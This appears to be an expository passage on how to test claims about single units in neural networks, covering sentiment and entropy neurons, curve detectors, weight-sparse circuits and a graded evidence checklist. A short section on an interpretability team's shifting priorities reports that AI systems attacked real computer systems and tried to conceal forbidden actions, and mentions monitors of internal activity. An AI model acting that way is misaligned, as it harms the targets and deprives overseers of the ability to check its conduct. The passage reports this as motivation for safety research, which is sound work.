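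Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that conclusion by training new classifiers with and without the neuron. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
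| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the neuron made almost no difference, so the other units must contain nearly all of the same information. Some other single units did about as well as the sentiment neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets gave a better classifier than the sentiment neuron alone. Comparing 100 units with one is a little unfair, but the result refutes the idea that the model stores sentiment in a single place.

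Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment neuron from the data they gave to a classifier and then retrained the classifier, so it could learn to use the other units instead. They left the neuron in the language model. The experiment shows that information about sentiment is redundant, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron to predict text. Later papers, including the one by Hayne and colleagues, cite it, not quite accurately, as a case in which ablating a selective neuron did little damage.

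Radford and colleagues had already found that the neuron influences what the model writes. When they fixed it at 1 while the model wrote reviews, the reviews were positive, and when they fixed it at −1, they were mostly negative. However, holding a neuron at an extreme value for a whole review is a stronger intervention than removing it, and other units might normally have much the same influence.

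### Effects that the inputs don't reveal

A neuron's effect can even be the opposite of what its activations suggest. Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 neurons that are active much more often when the next word is, say, a year. The output weights of such a neuron show that it makes years less likely, though someone who looked only at its activations would probably conclude that it predicts years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model gets a well-balanced estimate by combining them with neurons that make years more likely.

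Researchers found another unusual neuron by looking only at weights. It had some of the largest weights in the medium-sized GPT-2, but almost no direct effect on which word the model favoured. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights, so they should persist only if they are useful. The researchers proposed that the neuron controls how confident the model is, and called such neurons entropy neurons. They describe them as performing an action instead of representing a feature, much as motor neurons do in the body.

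Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism. Before a language model scores the possible next words, it rescales its final list of numbers to a standard size, a step called layer normalization. Suppose the list has only two numbers, and rescaling divides both by the length of the list, √(x₁² + x₂²). The score of word A is four times the rescaled first number, the score of word B is always 0, and neither score depends on the second number. An entropy neuron adds 4 to the second number:

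| | List | After rescaling | Score of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 | 98% |
| Neuron active | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4 | 92% |

The neuron writes only to a number that the scores ignore, but rescaling then shrinks all the other numbers. Word A is still the most likely word, but its probability is lower. In a real model, the small GPT-2, about 12 of the 768 directions in the final list have almost no influence on the scores, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those.

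To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed neurons at their average values and measured the change in the model's error twice, once normally and once with the rescaling factor held constant. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the change was much smaller with the factor held constant, so most of their effect passed through the rescaling. They found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B, where removing them changed the model's confidence but rarely its preferred word.

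When a 100-token passage appeared twice in a row, the small GPT-2 became very confident the second time because it could copy from the first. One entropy neuron became more active during the repetition, and preventing this increase lowered the uncertainty of the predictions by up to 70 percent. The neuron seems to act as a hedge, since it slightly increases the model's error when the favoured word is right and greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

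We can learn something about this neuron from its inputs, because its activity rises with repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues traced part of the rise to particular components that detect repetition. But "responds to repeated text" would be a poor guide to the neuron's function. The description would equally fit a neuron that helps the model copy, whereas this one limits the confidence that copying brings.

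### Tests of neurons since 2025

Work on entropy neurons led to an unusually clear test of how a neuron's function depends on the rest of the network. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 retrained to work without layer normalization. In the original medium-sized model, fixing the three strongest entropy neurons at their averages lowered prediction uncertainty by more than 3 percent but changed the error by only 0.1 percent. In the version without layer normalization, removing the same neurons had almost no effect on the error. A model retrained similarly but with normalization still showed an effect, though a smaller one than the original, so retraining alone doesn't explain why the effect nearly disappeared.

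Entropy neurons may influence what a model says as well as how confident it is. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing them made models switch more often from knowledge learned in training to information in the text they were given. Removing any group of neurons can change some predictions, but for Phi-1.5, the amount of switching was in the top 1 percent of the results from removing 100 random sets of the same size.

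For most neurons, the effect of removing just one may be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured how removing neurons from a model with 250,880 of them changed its error on written-out reasoning. The median effect of one neuron was 0.000024, while disturbances no larger than the computer's rounding errors changed the error by about 0.0001. Two halves of the test data also gave almost unrelated rankings of the neurons, with a correlation of 0.059. Such a ranking is mostly noise, so it can't show whether neurons with clear patterns are more important.

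Redundancy can cause such tiny effects. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model in which one readable unit distinguished function words, such as "the" and "of", from words with more content. Removing this unit's output barely changed the predictions. Removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer, and so from every unit that carried the same distinction, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The paper concludes that such a unit reliably indicates when the model is using a feature, even if the model doesn't need that unit. The ratio would be more informative if the absolute damage were also given, since removing a random direction may do very little.

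Removing many neurons at once gives clearer results. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* tested the "Rosetta neurons" of Pythia-160M, which have close counterparts in GPT-2. Setting all 2,672 of them (about 7 percent of the model's neurons) to zero worsened its predictions much more than removing random sets of the same size from the same layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* also reports that removing neurons that recur across training runs significantly increases the error, especially in the first layer. Researchers have also tested much smaller groups, such as the seven to nine neurons that *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links to plural endings, verb agreement and copying.

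The Rosetta neurons are more selective than average, but the researchers chose them because they recur, so the experiment doesn't test whether selectivity predicts importance. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) starts from selectivity instead, identifying neurons in an image-reconstruction network that respond to speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images. Their activations closely followed the noise's effect on the distribution of pixel values, so they seemed likely to be causing the poorer reconstructions, but restoring their activations didn't improve the reconstructions.

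## What evidence would justify a claim about one unit's function?

Researchers disagree about how much evidence it takes to say what a unit does for a network, and about whether single units are worth studying. Critics cite neat findings about single elements that explained very little, but defenders have tested a few units in so many ways that coincidence no longer plausibly explains the results.

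### What the critics ask for

Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to make claims that an experiment could disprove, and they show how by improving a bad claim step by step. The first version is that selective units are the foundation of a network's function. No experiment could disprove this, because "foundation" is too vague. A slightly better version is that a network will contain selective units if selectivity matters. An experiment could disprove this, but finding a few selective units proves little unless we know how many to expect by chance and whether they could exist even if selectivity did not matter.

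A third version predicts that ablating selective units will lower accuracy. The recommended version also specifies where and by how much. If a network needs single units that are selective for curves, removing them should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and removing the more selective ones should lower it more. This version's rival hypothesis is that the network relies on combinations of units, in which case removing a curve direction that mixes several units should lower accuracy more than removing single units.

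The prediction may be too strict, since removing a highly selective unit might do no damage if the network has many near-duplicates of it. But if the prediction failed, the researcher would at least have a reason to look for the duplicates.

Leavitt and Morcos also ask researchers to measure what they now judge by eye, because a picture can seem to confirm what the viewer already believes. They advise researchers to be more suspicious of a picture the more convincing it looks. They also want methods meant to help people understand a network to be tested in experiments with people. They cite one study in which maps of a network's decisions did not help people predict its answers, and another in which the maps helped only a little.

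One of their examples, from Huszár, shows how wrong intuition can be. Suppose a unit's activation measures how probable an image is as random noise, in which each of 10,000 pixels varies around grey along a bell curve. Grey is the most probable value for every pixel, so the most probable single image is plain grey, and feature visualization will produce a grey square. A typical noise image is about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the grey one, but there are so many possible noise images that virtually every sample looks like static. The visualization correctly shows the unit's maximum but gives almost no information about the images the unit distinguishes.

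A more recent critique, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), points out that networks with random weights can give plausible-looking results in pixel maps, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses. An untrained control is therefore useful for experiments that intervene in a network, too. The title refers to a similar result from 2009, when neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

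Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. They also stress identifiability, or whether the measurements could single out one explanation. Removing one unit at a time, for example, can't distinguish a useless unit from one with an exact copy.

### A chip that people already understand

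We can check whether the usual methods explain a system by trying them on one that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried them on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers designed this chip, so we know how it works.

Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time. Some removals made no difference, some stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. By the usual reasoning, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong would be specialized for that game. They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the pixel most recently shown on the screen, much as the firing of a cell in the visual cortex varies with light. But neither finding reveals that the transistors help carry out simple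 operations, such as adding two numbers.

Such a result could arise if Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games that used a certain instruction. Removing a transistor that only this instruction needs would then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other games running, even though the transistor is not specific to that game.

The comparison with neural networks is inexact. The chip plays Donkey Kong because of a program in its memory, and the same transistors could run a spreadsheet. Training sets a network's weights for its task, so a unit may be more closely related to the task than a transistor is. But the chip experiment still shows that a specific loss after ablation doesn't identify a unit's role. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bed unit, accuracy fell most for youth hostels, and that loss alone wouldn't be enough to infer that the unit responds to beds.

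Recordings from the brain give another reason for caution. In 2020, de Vries and colleagues published a survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas of the mouse cortex, recorded while mice watched gratings, photographs, film clips and other images. The largest group of neurons did not respond reliably to any of them, and this group was larger in higher visual areas. Standard models of visual responses described many of the neurons poorly. The famous receptive fields, such as those of Hubel and Wiesel, come from cells that responded well enough to map.

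Neurons without a reliable response may still have a function. They might respond to images the mice never saw, or to the mice's movements. But researchers who study artificial networks shouldn't assume that every unit has a preferred stimulus.

### Ten units that detect curves

The most thorough case for single units concerns ten channels in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, chose them partly because most researchers already agreed that networks detect edges, and curves are only slightly more complex. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can produce any number of test images.

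Cammarata and colleagues separate several claims that "this unit detects curves" could mean. The first is that curves themselves activate the unit, rather than something that tends to accompany them. The others are that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, that it has no important second function, and that the curve-detecting units together cover all orientations. They call the first claim "causality". By this they mean that curves cause the unit to activate, which leaves open whether the unit affects the network's output.

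#### Photographs and drawings

Feature visualizations of these units always showed curves, even when the researchers made the procedure produce varied images. For one of them, unit 379, they also sampled photographs from across its full range of activations. The photographs that activated it most had clear curves at its preferred orientation, and weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The most negative values before the ReLU came from curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation.

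Many of the images that most activated the unit showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers calculated the contribution of each unit in the layer below by multiplying its activation by the weight connecting it to the unit. They then synthesized an image of the contributing features, which showed the curves in the photographs.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong orientation and unrelated images. When the unit was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But strong activations were rare, and many images that activated the unit weakly were unrelated.

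To judge how much the weak activations matter, Cammarata and colleagues calculated how much each level of activation adds to the unit's average:

contribution to the average = activation × share of images with that activation

If a unit has an activation of 10 on 10 percent of images and 200 on another 1 percent, the weak activations add 1 to its average activation and the strong ones add 2. For unit 379, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of its average.

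That leaves 45 percent for everything else. The researchers attribute this to labelling errors and noisy images, and their synthesized images revealed faint curves in many photographs that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. They may be right, but this evidence is weaker than the blind test it is supposed to correct, because someone who knows that an image activated a curve detector is likely to find a curve in it. A fairer test would have someone label the synthesized images blind as well, mixed with images made for other units.

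Drawings allowed better control. A simple curve could raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Straight edges activated the unit only partly, and angles activated it more strongly as the researchers rounded them. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

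The researchers then plotted tuning curves, which show how a unit's activation depends on one property of the image. As they rotated a photograph that activated one curve unit, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit tuned to the next orientation rose. We would expect this if the units detect rotated versions of the same shape.

#### Weights, later layers and a replacement

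Olah and colleagues add three arguments based on the network's connections. The curve units get much of their input from simpler curve units in the layer before. Each connection between two such units is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, and when the units have the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along a curve. The later unit therefore responds to short pieces of curve arranged in a larger one. In the next layer, units that respond to shapes such as circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors and combine it as we would expect.

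The third argument comes from replacing learned units with handmade ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. Its units responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations much as the learned units do. This is a demanding test, because an explanation that left out an essential step would produce units that failed to detect curves. The handmade units handled colours and textures poorly, however, so the explanation covers the core of the algorithm but not all of it.

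Each line of evidence has a different weakness. Photographs contain clocks and other distractions, drawings are unlike photographs, and a reading of the weights can overlook many small ones. They are unlikely to all suggest curves by mistake, so the claim that these units detect curves is about as secure as any claim about a unit in a large network.

Other claims are less secure. Olah and colleagues accept that the units might occasionally respond to something other than curves. The units also leave two large gaps in the range of orientations, and other units that respond to two orientations only partly fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps, so studying single units had not revealed them all. None of the arguments measures how much InceptionV1 needs the curve units. Leavitt and Morcos's test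 would measure this by removing the units and checking whether the network gets worse at recognizing round objects.

#### The cost per unit

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve units and spent months. If "months" means three, studying all of the roughly 10,000 units in InceptionV1 with the same effort per unit would take 250 years. They reply that the main function of a group of units is usually clear at a glance, as it was for the curve units. But the critics distrust this kind of first impression. Months of work confirmed it for one promising group, which doesn't tell us how often first impressions are right.

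### From ten units to a whole model

Cammarata now argues more broadly, in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most units in modern networks are readable and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing ones in InceptionV1. The essay attributes those units to the network's design. In versions with newer design features but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's units were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Units in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

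The essay also withdraws an influential example of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread over several dog units, as if the network were storing it for later use. Cammarata now says that no later unit uses that combination of dog units.

Cammarata reports preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. About 90 percent of these halves had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons in an older model interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

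Better tools and newer models may account for much of this difference, but the standard has also changed. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how weak an activation counts and what qualifies as a single job. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later also responded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata sees the later responses as extensions of one job. Watching a neuron during training can test that account, but someone who sees only the trained neuron could connect almost any two phrases through some chain of associations. A useful control would be to mix the responses of two different neurons and see how often judges still find a chain.

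A companion study from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, gives better evidence because it tests descriptions of neurons by what they predict. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero raised the model's error by only 2.9 percent, so most of what the neurons contribute comes from their strong activations. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote the descriptions, which costs far less than months of human work.

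In one test, another model used a description of the neuron to predict whether a passage would activate it, and was right 95 percent of the time. But the activating passages were compared with random text, so a description that was too broad could also do well. A second test is closer to function. The researchers ablated a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage. If ablation raised the error by 100 points and the best possible replacement could remove 80, the predicted activations would remove about 58. A description that missed what the model gets from the neuron would not achieve this.

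The test applied to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues found that some neurons are polysemantic. They claim that each neuron's important activations serve a few purposes, which a short description can cover. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that each neuron has one meaning.

### Training a network to be readable

We can try to train a network whose units are easier to explain, instead of explaining the units of an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI published in November 2025. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

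The models learned from Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of neurons and other components and the connections between them, that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. They required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.15, or 86 percent, for the correct answer. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

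The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron is active for either kind of opening mark. Another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

In one circuit for nested lists, a model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Suppose the signal is 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for everything else. After ten symbols, a simple list has an average of 1/10 and a nested list 2/10, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But after 20 symbols, the nested list's average is only 2/20, which is below the threshold. Researchers who studied the circuit therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did.

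Gao and colleagues spent about a day of one researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. Only some of the neurons in these circuits had a single meaning across all the training data. Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models in ability, but they have early results from using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

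#### Readable circuits that the model does not use

A replication in February 2026 confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these look interpretable, but it also found that the circuits can misrepresent the model. One test used a deliberately absurd task in which the next word should be "is" after a sentence opening with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. No model would have learned this rule from ordinary text, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 components that followed it more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten components.

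Some components also changed their meaning. One was active for men's names in the complete model but for women's names in the circuit.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A model can get "him" by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Both rules work if one name is male and the other female, and the search used only sentences of that kind. If both names are male, the second rule gives "her". The complete model gave the correct word an average probability of 81 percent in such cases, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Many of the circuits gave the correct word a probability near zero. Repeating the search from different random starting points produced circuits that followed different rules.

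Such errors can happen because the search selects which components to remove. Suppose two components add 5 and −5 to the score of some word. They cancel in the complete model, but if the search removes only the second, the score rises by 5, and the circuit can give an answer that the complete model doesn't. A better test might also remove random sets of the components outside the circuit, or sets chosen to make the explanation fail. If the circuit produces the model's answer, removing these sets shouldn't change it.

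The replication set removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the search for circuits and doesn't settle whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. It also doesn't undermine the result on nested lists, because the full model made the predicted mistake.

### A change of goals at Anthropic

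Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a network completely by breaking it down into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. The team now concentrates more on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, because a complete explanation has proved difficult and some safety work is urgent (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

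One reason is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so researchers need ways to monitor its internal activity directly. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved practical, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

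These are reasons to spend time differently, but they don't show that single units lack describable functions. Tigges and colleagues had reported encouraging results on neurons three weeks before Lindsey's update. But an investigator who wants to know why a model concealed something needs to find the cause, and even a fully accurate catalogue of neurons might not contain it.

### Claims and the evidence they need

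The claims below run from modest to ambitious and use dogs as the example. A later claim can be true without all the earlier ones being true. An entropy neuron, for instance, can affect a language model's confidence even if its inputs have no obvious theme.

1. "This unit depends on these pixels here." Change the pixels in this photograph and run the network again. The activation should change more than it does when you change equally large areas elsewhere. Try at least two kinds of replacement, since a grey square can have an effect of its own. A gradient is enough only if the claim is about very small changes.

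2. "Training produced this dependence." Make the same map for units in several networks with random weights, and repeat any selection you made in the trained network. The pattern should be clearly stronger in the trained unit than in the untrained ones.

3. "Dogs activate this unit." Add dogs to new images and remove them from others, while keeping the backgrounds the same. The activation should rise and fall accordingly. A set of top-activating images isn't enough, because the dogs in them may all be standing on grass.

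4. "This unit detects dogs." Use new photographs from the whole range of activations, including wolves, rugs and other things that resemble dogs, and have someone label them without seeing the activations. Report what share of dogs activate the unit and what share of the images that activate it show dogs, in a collection with a realistic number of dogs.

5. "This unit detects only dogs." Explain the weak activations too, and search actively for other inputs that activate the unit. The weights leading into it should show how it detects dogs and give no sign of a second cause. Even for the curve units, this evidence did not exclude rare exceptions.

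6. "This unit affects the network's output." Fix the unit at its average activation and measure the change on new images. The change should be larger than the change from removing random directions of similar strength in the same layer.

7. "This unit helps the network recognize dogs." Predict before the ablation that dogs will suffer, so that you aren't picking the worst result among hundreds of classes. Accuracy on dogs should then fall more than accuracy on other classes, and more than it does after the removal of comparable units. Raising the activation moderately should make the network more likely to answer "dog".

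8. "The network relies on this unit to recognize dogs." The loss in accuracy on dogs has to be large, and it has to remain large when you vary the images and the way you ablate the unit. Restoring only the activations that "dog" predicts should bring back most of the lost accuracy, because otherwise the network may be using the unit for something else. If removing the unit alone does little harm but removing it together with its near-duplicates does a lot, the network relies on the group, and the claim should be about the group.
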